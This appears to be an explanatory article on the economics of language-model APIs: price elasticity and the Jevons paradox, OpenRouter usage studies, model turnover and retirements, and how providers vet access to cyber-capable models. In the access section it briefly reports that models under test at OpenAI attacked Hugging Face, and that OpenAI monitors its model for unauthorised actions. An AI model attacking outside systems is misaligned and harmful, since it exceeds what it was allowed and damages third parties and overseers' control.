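The best argument for limits as a safety measure is that they give the provider more time to notice abuse. The most an abuser can obtain is roughly the number of accounts, multiplied by the limit on each, multiplied by the time before the provider notices. Halving the time to detection therefore reduces this maximum as much as halving the limit, without inconveniencing honest customers. But if nobody is watching an account, a limit only slows the abuse. OpenAI's example of misuse is someone flooding the API to overload it, which is the kind of attack that rate limits handle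 best.

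## How much usage grows when prices fall

When the price falls, customers pay less for each token but use more tokens, so their total spending can rise or fall. Price elasticity, the percentage change in usage for a one percent change in price, determines which happens. It is normally negative because usage rises when the price falls, but economists often leave out the minus sign.

Suppose a firm uses 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million, for a bill of $100, and the price then falls by 10 percent. If the firm then uses 5 percent more tokens, its elasticity is 0.5 and its bill falls to $94.50. If it uses 20 percent more, its elasticity is 2 and its bill rises to $108. At an elasticity of 1, the bill stays roughly the same.

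Percentages are misleading for large changes, because a price that falls by 50 percent has to rise by 100 percent to get back to where it started. Economists therefore use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new usage ÷ old usage) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

After a 90 percent price cut, usage has to rise tenfold for spending to stay the same. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.7, usage rises fivefold and spending halves. If it is 1.1, usage rises 12.6-fold and spending grows by about a quarter.

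In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Many people expect a Jevons paradox in AI, in which cheaper tokens lead to higher total spending and more computing. Demirer and colleagues show that, if competition keeps prices equal to costs, this happens when the elasticity of total demand is above 1.

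### One seller's gain and the market's growth

Suppose two companies run the same open-weight model, and each handles 100 billion tokens a day. The first cuts its price by 10 percent, and 15 billion tokens a day move to it from the second. The first company's usage has risen by 15 percent, an elasticity of 1.5, but total usage hasn't changed.

A creator that cuts a model's price may also win work from rival models, or from its own older ones, without anyone using more AI. Total usage grows only when people use a model for work they would otherwise have left undone or done without AI.

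Elasticity is therefore normally larger for one seller than for one model, and larger for one model than for the whole market. A company setting a price mostly needs to know the elasticity for one seller, but whether the Jevons paradox occurs depends on the elasticity for the whole market. Most available estimates are for individual sellers or models.

### Switching between providers of the same model

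Demirer and colleagues estimated how usage responds when providers charge different prices for the same open-weight model. They used 32,539 daily records of how many tokens each provider processed for each model on OpenRouter. They left out closed models, whose prices hardly differ between providers.

The estimated elasticity was 0.55 with adjustments only for the date, speed, delay and context length. That figure is probably too low, because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Adjusting for the model raised the estimate to 1.08. The paper's preferred estimate, 1.11, also adjusts for each provider's usual popularity with users of a given model and for daily changes in demand for that model.

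The standard error is 0.22, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter's customers can let its software choose the provider, partly on price, so some of the measured response may come from the software and not from customers' own decisions.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, because the elasticity for the whole market should be well below that for one provider. They don't rule it out over longer periods, since firms may take time to decide whether and how to use language models.

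### Switching between models

How usage responds to price differences between models is harder to measure. In a simple comparison of models on OpenRouter in 2025, a 10 percent lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. But this comparison mixes expensive, capable models with cheap, weak ones, so differences in quality can hide much of the effect of price.

Creators rarely change a model's price, which makes it hard to avoid this problem by following one model over time. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an honours thesis at New York University, examined 53 models over 27 weeks. Changes in a model's own price accounted for only 0.02 percent of the variation in prices. Lisk therefore combined each creator's models into flagship, balanced and value groups, which gave 20 products and 456 weekly observations. The average price of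 a group moved much more, and the estimated elasticity was 0.78.

A group's average price can fall when customers move to its cheaper models, even if no company cuts a price. Lisk used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but the result still describes groups, not individual models. It also depends on the share of AI usage that takes place outside OpenRouter, which nobody knows and Lisk assumed to be half. If the share is a third, the elasticity rises to 1.10, and if it is 60 percent, to 1.21. At two-thirds, the calculation fails, implying that higher prices increase usage.

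Lisk's finding about which products compete with each other depends less on that assumption. When the price of a typical product rises by 10 percent, usage of another product rises by about 1.3 percent if both are open or both are closed, and by less than 0.1 percent if one is open and the other is closed. A cheaper closed model should therefore take most of its customers from other closed models.

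The newest estimates come from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a paper mainly about how quickly models lose their value. They compared 261 model versions on OpenRouter, adjusting for benchmark ability, speed and other features, and found an elasticity of about 0.7. They also tried to use the arrival of DeepSeek's very cheap models in January 2025 as a natural experiment, but the same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, so it didn't isolate DeepSeek's effect.

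Another estimate comes from cases where a creator changed the price of a closed version that was already on sale. The elasticity was 0.87, with a 95 percent interval from 0.36 to 1.49, after allowing for the time customers take to respond. Half of the eventual change in usage takes about five and a half weeks, and only about a third comes in the first three weeks, because customers have to test a model on their own work before they switch.

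An elasticity below 1 is odd for a company with any control over its price. The company could raise its profit by charging more, because it would take in more money and process fewer tokens. Lisk suggests that companies may be keeping prices low to attract users who will later find it hard to leave. The estimates may also be too low. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks don't measure, which would make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

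Zhang and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from profit margins. If a seller maximises its profit, its margin as a share of the price equals one divided by the elasticity. A margin of 73 percent implies an elasticity of about 1.4, or about 1.9 if the company allows for the fact that a price cut on one model draws customers from its others. But the 73 percent comes from comparing what creators of open-weight models charge with what the cheapest other host charges. OpenAI's or Anthropic's margins could be quite different, and a company trying to grow quickly may not be maximising its current profit.

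### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A promotion in the summer of 2026 changed prices much more than these studies could usually observe. GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol launched on 9 July. On 27 July OpenAI began offering Luna and Terra at half price through OpenRouter. Three days later it cut their list prices, by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra, and the half-price offer applied to the new prices. From then until 14 August, Luna therefore cost 90 percent less on OpenRouter than at launch, and Terra 60 percent less. Sol stayed at full price.

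OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily usage during the 19-day promotion with the average for 8–26 July. The table adds the approximate change in spending and the implied elasticity, both calculated from the 90 and 60 percent price cuts.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price (input / output) | $1 / $6 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| Price, 27–29 July | $0.50 / $3 | $1.25 / $7.50 | $5 / $30 |
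| Price, 30 July–14 August | $0.10 / $0.60 | $1 / $6 | $5 / $30 |
| Daily tokens, compared with before | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.11 times |
| Daily spending, compared with before | About 1.4 times | About 2.2 times | About 1.1 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 | None (no price change) |

Luna's customers used 13.8 times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, so they spent 1.38 times as much, and the elasticity is ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10, or 1.14. Terra's customers used 5.6 times as many tokens at two-fifths of the price, so they spent 2.24 times as much, and the elasticity is ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5, or 1.88. These figures assume that customers kept the same mix of input, output and cached text.

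They also don't account for the first three days, when the price of both models had fallen by only half. If customers had used Luna as heavily on those days as they did later, spending would have been about 2.2 times its earlier level. Usage was probably lower at first, so the true figure is likely between 1.4 and 2.2. The three days make little difference for Terra.

On these figures, customers spent more on both models despite much lower prices. The timing suggests that the discounts caused at least part of the increase. Sol's usage rose only from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion tokens a day during the promotion, then jumped when it got its own half-price offer on 17 August.

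### How much of the increase came from the lower prices

Luna and Terra were less than three weeks old when the promotion began, so some customers were still testing them or hadn't tried them yet. OpenRouter's baseline includes 8 July, the day before the launch. Usage would probably have grown without a discount. The lower price increased spending on Luna only if its usage would otherwise have grown by less than 38 percent. For Terra, the threshold is much higher, at 124 percent.

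Sol, which launched on the same day, gives some idea of that underlying growth. It grew by only 11 percent. Dividing the other models' growth by Sol's reduces the elasticities slightly, to about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. But Sol isn't an ideal comparison, because developers often try a flagship immediately, while a firm may test a small model for weeks before using it for high-volume work. Some of Sol's customers may also have moved to the discounted models, in which case Sol's growth would understate the underlying growth. Zhang and colleagues find that a new frontier model's share of usage within an application peaks after about four weeks. For models launched on 9 July, that would have been in the middle of the promotion.

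Comparing Luna with Terra gives another rough check. If both models had the same elasticity, and everything apart from price, including the launch and the publicity, multiplied their usage by the same factor, then the two results fit an elasticity of about 0.65, with other causes tripling usage. A calculation from two models is weak evidence, and customers of a small model may well be more sensitive to price than those of a mid-sized one. But the figure is close to the estimates from the larger studies, and the calculation shows how much the estimated elasticity depends on what would have happened without the discount.

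Some of the usage may also have come from other sellers of the same models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows that Amazon matched OpenAI's new list prices on 30 July. OpenRouter charged half as much, so a customer already using Luna on Amazon's service could save money by moving the same requests to OpenRouter. OpenRouter would record this as growth even though the customer's total usage had not changed.

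The later offer on Sol had a similar weakness. Vercel's rival gateway also had the offer, but not for customers who brought their own OpenAI key (Zheng, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*). Those customers could halve their costs by letting Vercel bill them instead.

### Where the extra usage came from

OpenAI's Luna and Terra models together rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies.

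This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the extra tokens had previously gone to those companies. For example, customers might have used 1,000 tokens before the promotion: 7 on Luna and Terra, 64 on other OpenAI models and 929 on other companies' models. If they then raised their use of Luna and Terra to 84 tokens and changed nothing else, the two models' share would rise to 7.8 percent. Customers would still use 929 tokens on the other companies' models, but those companies' share would fall by 6.6 points, which is more than it actually fell.

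Usage of most other companies' models rose during the promotion, although Anthropic's didn't. Some of that usage might have grown even faster without the discounts, so customers may still have switched. OpenAI's other models provide better evidence of switching. They lost 1.9 points, compared with about half a point in the hypothetical case, and their usage excluding Sol fell slightly. Customers may have moved some of that work to Luna and Terra, or may have been leaving the older models anyway.

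The records are consistent with a lot of new usage on OpenRouter, but they can't establish how much of it was new overall rather than moved from other providers. That would require tracking the same customers' usage across OpenRouter, Amazon, OpenAI and any other provider they used.

### After the promotion

More than 100,000 customers used Luna or Terra during the promotion. About 32 percent of them used one of the models again in the six days after it ended, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. OpenRouter excluded accounts it classed as "churned" but did not explain the term. If those accounts included customers who left in August, the true share who stayed was lower.

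After their prices doubled, the two models processed 1.38 times as many tokens a day as they had during the promotion. With an elasticity of 1.1, usage should have fallen by more than half. In posts about the study, OpenRouter (2026) attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. These customers may have tested the models while they were cheap and then moved their main work to them, in which case the temporary discount had a lasting effect. Or they may have been planning to use the models all along.

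Six days is too short to tell. Sol's discount began on the third day and could have drawn customers away from the other two models, and the last day's data may be incomplete. That leaves only Saturday 15 and Sunday 16 August as a clean comparison, and many of the customers who hadn't come back by then may have had no work to do over the weekend.

OpenAI's list-price cuts were also permanent, so prices had not returned to their launch level. Customers who stayed did so at the new list prices and may not have paid the old ones.

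### Does the episode support the Jevons paradox?

The promotion probably raised spending on Terra through OpenRouter, and perhaps on Luna, but that isn't enough to support the Jevons paradox. Suppose a customer moves $100 of work from another model to one that costs a fifth as much. Spending on the cheaper model rises by $20, but the customer's total spending falls by $80. OpenRouter's study reports total tokens and market shares but not total spending across all models, so the effect on total spending is unclear even within OpenRouter's marketplace.

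Spending is also a poor guide to computing use here. OpenAI attributed its list-price cuts to greater efficiency, but the additional half-price offer was a promotion that did not reduce the computing needed for each token. Luna almost certainly used much more computing than before, whether or not customers spent more on it. The effect on total computing depends on how much work moved from other models and how much computing those models needed, and the study covers neither.

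Changes over several years look more like what Jevons described. Zhang and colleagues find that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Over that period, the average price paid per token fell by 17 percent a year, while the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 71 percent a year. OpenRouter's growth partly reflects customers joining the marketplace, but spending has risen elsewhere too. Growth rates cited by Zhang and colleagues imply that OpenAI's total revenue was roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's was growing about four and a half times.

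Falling prices can't explain all of this growth, at least with elasticities like those above. A decline of 71 percent a year for two years and eight months leaves the price at about 4 percent of its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.9, usage would have risen about 20-fold, but on OpenRouter it rose nearly 14,000-fold. Models also became able to do more kinds of work, and coding agents began to send long histories with every call.

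But cheaper tokens may have made some of those agents affordable. A study that follows customers for a few weeks would miss this effect, because companies need time to build new products and find customers for them. The long-run elasticity could therefore be above 1 even if the short-run elasticity is well below it. A provider or marketplace could test this by charging randomly chosen customers less for a year and comparing their total spending on AI, including spending elsewhere, with that of customers who pay the normal price.

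## What price changes do to older and newer models

Closed models mostly keep their launch price, and newer ones tend to cost about the same, so customers usually get better value by moving to a newer model. Demirer and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices. A customer starting a new project then has little reason to choose the older model.

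Creators also tend to save their price cuts for new models. Anthropic made a 67 percent cut in late 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, according to YipitData, a market research company. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* shows that most Opus traffic on the gateway went to Opus 4.1 in October 2025 and to Opus 4.5 by January 2026.

An older model is likely to keep more customers if its successor costs more, because some won't think the improvement is worth the money. A cheap new small model may take few customers from it, if people mainly use the small model for work they wouldn't have paid a more expensive one to do. And if the older model has open weights, other companies can keep hosting it and cut its price, whatever its creator does.

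### What happened when new models launched

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined three launches. Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, later examined six, comparing each new model with the five most popular models at the time, from about 20 days before the launch to 20 days after.

If customers move work from an old model to a new one, the old one's usage should fall as the new one's rises. Reading the charts this way means assuming that nothing else, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, affected usage at the same time. Fradkin also assumes that the launch itself didn't bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away. Demirer and colleagues assume that customers weren't forced to switch because the old model was being withdrawn.

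The clearest case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, by almost as much as usage of 3.7 rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Usage later shifted from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, but a substantial amount stayed with 3.7. Price can't explain why, since the two models cost about the same. Demirer and colleagues think the models differ in ways that benchmarks miss. Some customers may also have needed more than 20 days to test the new model.

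Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google launched on 5 February, was fast and cheap but not among the strongest models. It was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them visibly lost usage. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern. The pattern was less clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off as usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew, though with no sudden change at the launch. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week, while usage of Claude 4 Sonnet continued as before. But Grok was free on Roo Code, a popular coding app, so its growth is weak evidence of what happens when a new model has a normal price.

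Fradkin concludes that some of these models expanded the market, as do Demirer and colleagues, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Claude 3.7 replaced 3.5. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during the three months Fradkin studied. At that pace, the total grows by about 43 percent in 20 days, so a rival whose usage held steady would have lost 30 percent of its share. Total usage also stayed close to its trend at every major launch except Grok's, which is surprising if Gemini 2.0 Flash brought in much extra work.

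Demirer and colleagues counted the firms using each model on Microsoft Azure. The share using each of the two most popular existing models had been fairly flat, but it fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. GPT-4o was a clear improvement on GPT-4 and cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo. A firm leaves this count only when it stops using a model altogether, so many firms must have abandoned the old models within weeks.

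### How quickly the leading models change

The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens. The same ten handled about 30 percent in September, and none of them existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was very successful at its launch, had almost no usage by the end of the year.

Turnover was just as fast in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 led OpenRouter's ranking early in the year, but none of them was in the top ten by late October. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first for a week in late summer. It had also dropped out of the top ten by late October, about a month after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at half the price or less.

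Open-weight models seem to stay in use longer than closed ones. In one week in October, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained about 28 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while the version before it lost about 12 trillion. But much older versions were still heavily used. Among requests in the 10,000-token size band, the April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash received 225 million in a week and the newest V4.1 version received 215 million. Some old closed models are also still used for cheap, routine work. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, still received 89 million requests of this size.

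Firms are slower to drop a model than token counts suggest. Vercel found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month, although the older versions were still available. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand companies that use its monitoring software. In March 2026, 17 percent of them used Sonnet 4.6, which was then about a month old, but 19 percent still used Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o, by then nearly two years old, was the most common model in the records.

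The two findings are compatible because a company can move its busiest agent to a new model and leave several finished products on older ones. Vercel's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may switch sooner than most companies.

Some customers keep using the same model for months. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later left much sooner. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their software around it. But the paper counts anyone who came back during a month as staying, so the 40 percent may include people who had moved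 most of their work elsewhere.

### When the new model costs more

GPT-5.5 launched at twice the price of GPT-5.4, which should have made it a good test of whether a higher price for a new model keeps customers on the older one. But Summerville's study covered only customers who switched, so it doesn't show how many stayed with GPT-5.4. Vercel found that OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel's gateway tripled between March and April 2026. GPT-5.5 was on sale for only the last week of that period, so GPT-5.4 probably accounts for much of the increase.

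Developers disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 was better value. In a Hacker News discussion of Summerville's study, one developer who had measured the full cost of finished coding tasks said GPT-5.5 cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as GPT-5.4. That developer thought GPT-5.5 was worth the money only at its highest reasoning setting. Another preferred GPT-5.5 at low effort to GPT-5.4 at high effort.

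Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at twice the price of its Opus models. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the payments company Ramp, uses records from businesses that manage their AI spending through Ramp. A month after launch, Fable made up 6 percent of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol, at half Fable's price, made up 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. In late August, Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable's share of spending had stalled at about 11 percent.

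Vantage's *Model index* (2026), which covers a different set of customers, put Fable at 28.4 percent of spending on all companies' models in the first half of August. Only 3,224 developers had used Fable, compared with 13,463 for Claude Sonnet 5, but the average Fable user spent more than eleven times as much on it as the average Sonnet user spent on Sonnet. Fable's overall share therefore depends heavily on how many of these big spenders are in the sample.

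Fable also faced competition from a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched on 24 July at the same price as Opus 4.7, half of Fable's. Opus 5 beat Fable on at least two benchmarks, according to a West Virginia University newsletter (WVU, 2026). By mid-August it had risen from fifth to first in Vantage's ranking of models by spending, while Opus 4.8 had dropped from first to third.

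How quickly businesses moved from Sonnet 4.6 to the newer Sonnet 5 depends heavily on whose customers one counts. In Ramp's figures for July, which Willison reproduces, businesses spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on Sonnet 5, while in Vantage's figures for early August they spent five times as much on Sonnet 5 as on Sonnet 4.6.

### Most usage stays below the frontier

A new flagship model affects only part of the market, because most work goes to weaker, cheaper models. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the ability index that Demirer and colleagues used, but half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90 percent went to models scoring about 0.6 or less.

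*Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) found much the same on OpenRouter from November 2025 to May 2026. About 84 percent of tokens went to models that scored more than 10 percent below the best one available that week. In one week of August, six models handled 80 percent of the tokens in Tunguz's sample. Their average price was 50 cents per million tokens, one-fortieth of Fable 5's price. Tunguz, a venture investor, counted only the most popular models on OpenRouter and notes that customers may buy the strongest models directly from their creators.

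Ramp's business customers use more of the expensive models. Opus, Fable and Sol together handled 45 percent of their tokens in September 2026, down from a peak of 53 percent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some companies told Ramp they were making a cheaper model the default for all staff.

Tasks differ in how much ability they need and how quickly their users adopt new models. On OpenRouter in late 2025, the models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 as soon as each came out. Legal users also adopted new models quickly, even though they paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens, so adopting new models quickly doesn't have to mean choosing expensive ones. People using models for trivia and marketing hadn't yet moved to the latest version of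 their favourite model.

A cheap model can grow very fast without taking much revenue from expensive ones. Vercel reported that in May 2026 DeepSeek's share of the tokens on its gateway jumped from under 1 percent to 17 percent, while total tokens rose by 20 percent. For every 100 tokens customers used in April, they used 120 in May, about 20 of them on DeepSeek. The other models processed about as many tokens as before, yet customers spent roughly 40 percent more on them. DeepSeek may still have taken work that would otherwise have gone to the other models, since the gateway was growing quickly.

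### Choosing between an old model and a new one

Suppose a customer can choose between an old model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a new one that costs $0.90 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. A success then costs $0.83 with the old model ($0.50 ÷ 0.6) and $1.00 with the new one ($0.90 ÷ 0.9), so the old model is the better buy.

But failures often have costs of their own, such as an employee's time spent finding the mistake. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and costs a further L when it fails, then:

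expected cost per success = (c + (1 − s) × L) ÷ s

When L is $1, a success costs $1.50 with the old model and $1.11 with the new one. The last column of the table gives the price per attempt at which the old model would match the new one.

| Cost of each failure | Old model, per success | New model, per success | Price at which the old model would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.83 | $1.00 | $0.60 |
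| $0.30 | $1.03 | $1.03 | $0.50 |
| $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.11 | $0.27 |
| $1.80 | $2.03 | $1.20 | Free |

The new model becomes the better choice once a failure costs more than 30 cents. If a failure costs $1, the owner of the old model would have to cut its price by almost half to keep the customer. Above $1.80, failures would make the old model more expensive overall even if it were free to use. An old model can therefore stay competitive without a price cut in work where mistakes are harmless, but a cut may not help it where they are costly.

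The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model that fails at a hard task will often fail again, so a customer might try the old model once and send the tasks it fails to the new one. If failures cost nothing extra and the new model still succeeds 90 percent of the time on these harder tasks, each success costs $0.90 on average. This is less than using the new model for everything, so the customer has a reason to keep both.

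### Retirement dates

A creator can end these comparisons by retiring the old model. Google Cloud announces a Gemini model's retirement date after the next stable version comes out. It stops giving new customers access one month before that date, and once the model is retired, nobody can use it there at any price.

Hosted models can be retired soon after launch. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells Claude models, ended support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, five days before the first anniversary of its release. Customers who had preferred it to Claude 4 had to switch, and DigitalOcean recommended Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the model had been open-weight, they could have looked for another host or run it themselves.

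Moving to another model takes work even when the new one costs the same. GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, a guide for the software company's engineers, has them document changes in the model's behaviour and anything that might break. They then check that GitLab's systems support the new model, release it gradually while monitoring its performance, and remove references to the old one.

Sometimes the replacement is worse for the job. In the Hacker News discussion, a developer of language-learning software said they had to leave GPT-4.1 when Azure discontinued it. They found that the GPT-5 models were less accurate at this work, failed more often and cost more. The developer had to rewrite the whole system with much simpler prompts, moved to models from the French company Mistral, and eventually got better results than before. This is one person's account, but it suggests that discontinuing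 a model is also a risk for its creator, because a customer who has to rebuild anyway may switch to a competitor's model.

A retirement date also changes when it makes sense to switch models. Suppose switching costs a firm $10,000 in engineers' time and the new model saves it $500 a month. The firm would need 20 months to recover the cost, so it might keep the old model. But if the old model is due to shut down in six months, the firm will have to spend the $10,000 anyway, and switching now rather than at the deadline saves it $3,000. It might still wait if it expects a better model before the deadline, because if it switched now, it could have to pay for a second switch.

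## How providers decide who may use a model

Rate limits can slow a customer who wants a million answers, but to stop someone who needs only one, a provider has to refuse certain people or requests. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that hosting a model makes such refusals possible. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known hosted language model.

Shevlane points out that a model is a file as well as a tool, so anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and pass it on. Publishing only part of the model doesn't solve this, because the part is either too little to use or enough to use for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could do whatever they liked with the chatbot, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

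Hosting lets customers use a model without having its weights. The provider can monitor and block customers, change the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. But these controls work only if customers can't alter or copy the model, since someone with a copy could serve everyone the provider had refused.

The argument also assumes that no comparable open-weight model exists. If one does, refusing a customer does little more than inconvenience them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused. It then turned to an open Chinese model, which an attacker could have used just as freely. Responding to an attack may take less skill than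 carrying one out, so the case doesn't prove that open models can do everything the restricted ones can. The attack also started inside OpenAI, so checks on customers would have made no difference.

The creator must also protect the weights from theft and tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Telling them apart is especially hard in cybersecurity, because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask the same question.

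Even when all of this holds, the benefit is temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many competitors to have models as capable as its restricted Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Restricting a model therefore mainly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how much they fix before others catch up.

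### The checks a customer may meet

A provider usually starts with the customer's location. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and neither list includes China, Russia or Iran. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. People can disguise their location or buy through an unofficial reseller, so this check works best on companies that want to follow the rules.

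A company can also get around a country rule by opening a subsidiary abroad. To close this loophole, Anthropic stopped serving companies in September 2025 that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm lost access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic said such owners may have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services, and could use Claude to improve rival models. The rule is easier to apply than a test of intentions, but it excludes harmless companies, such as a Chinese-owned games studio, and doesn't stop criminals in supported countries.

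Most people can open an API account with little more than an email address and a payment card, but in April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it slower to open many accounts.

Providers also restrict what customers may do. For GPT-3, OpenAI considered some applications, such as extracting keywords, generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Developers can now build most products without asking first, and automated safeguards do much of the screening that reviewers used to do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, but anyone can still use those models to review code or fix known flaws.

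Customers who need more have to apply for it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |
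| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All applicants must prove their identity. Individuals must show a physical photo ID and possibly take a live selfie, while an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it does background checks on staff and controls their devices. A testing firm must also show that it is genuine, and a recent public credit for discovering a flaw is enough. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

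Approval to use Mythos covers only a customer's work on its own systems and independent searches for flaws. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model directly. A start-up therefore can't build a security chatbot on Mythos and sell it, even if it vets its customers carefully.

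Vetted access doesn't cost extra per token. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at the same price as the public Claude Fable 5.2. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but customers can't buy access to Mythos without being vetted.

Monitoring continues after approval. By default, customers who use Mythos must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This is risky for security teams, because their prompts may describe flaws in their systems that they haven't fixed yet. Anthropic is developing a system that would keep the data in storage the customer controls. In the meantime, it lets some customers keep their existing exemptions.

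OpenAI's models can respond differently depending on an account's history. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, so two customers paying the same price can get different answers to the same question. OpenAI also runs automated monitors to detect unauthorised actions by the model itself. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

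Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's place in its verification programme at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days and can keep using the public models.

### Three staged releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wanted defenders to use the model's abilities before similar ones spread to people who might misuse them.

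Glasswing had eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 for input and $125 for output. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

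Glasswing remained a separate scheme for six months. During that time, a US government order interrupted access to the model's successor, Mythos 5. In October Anthropic moved the partners into the Specialized Access tier. The public had already got most of the same abilities in June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that limit its help in dangerous areas.

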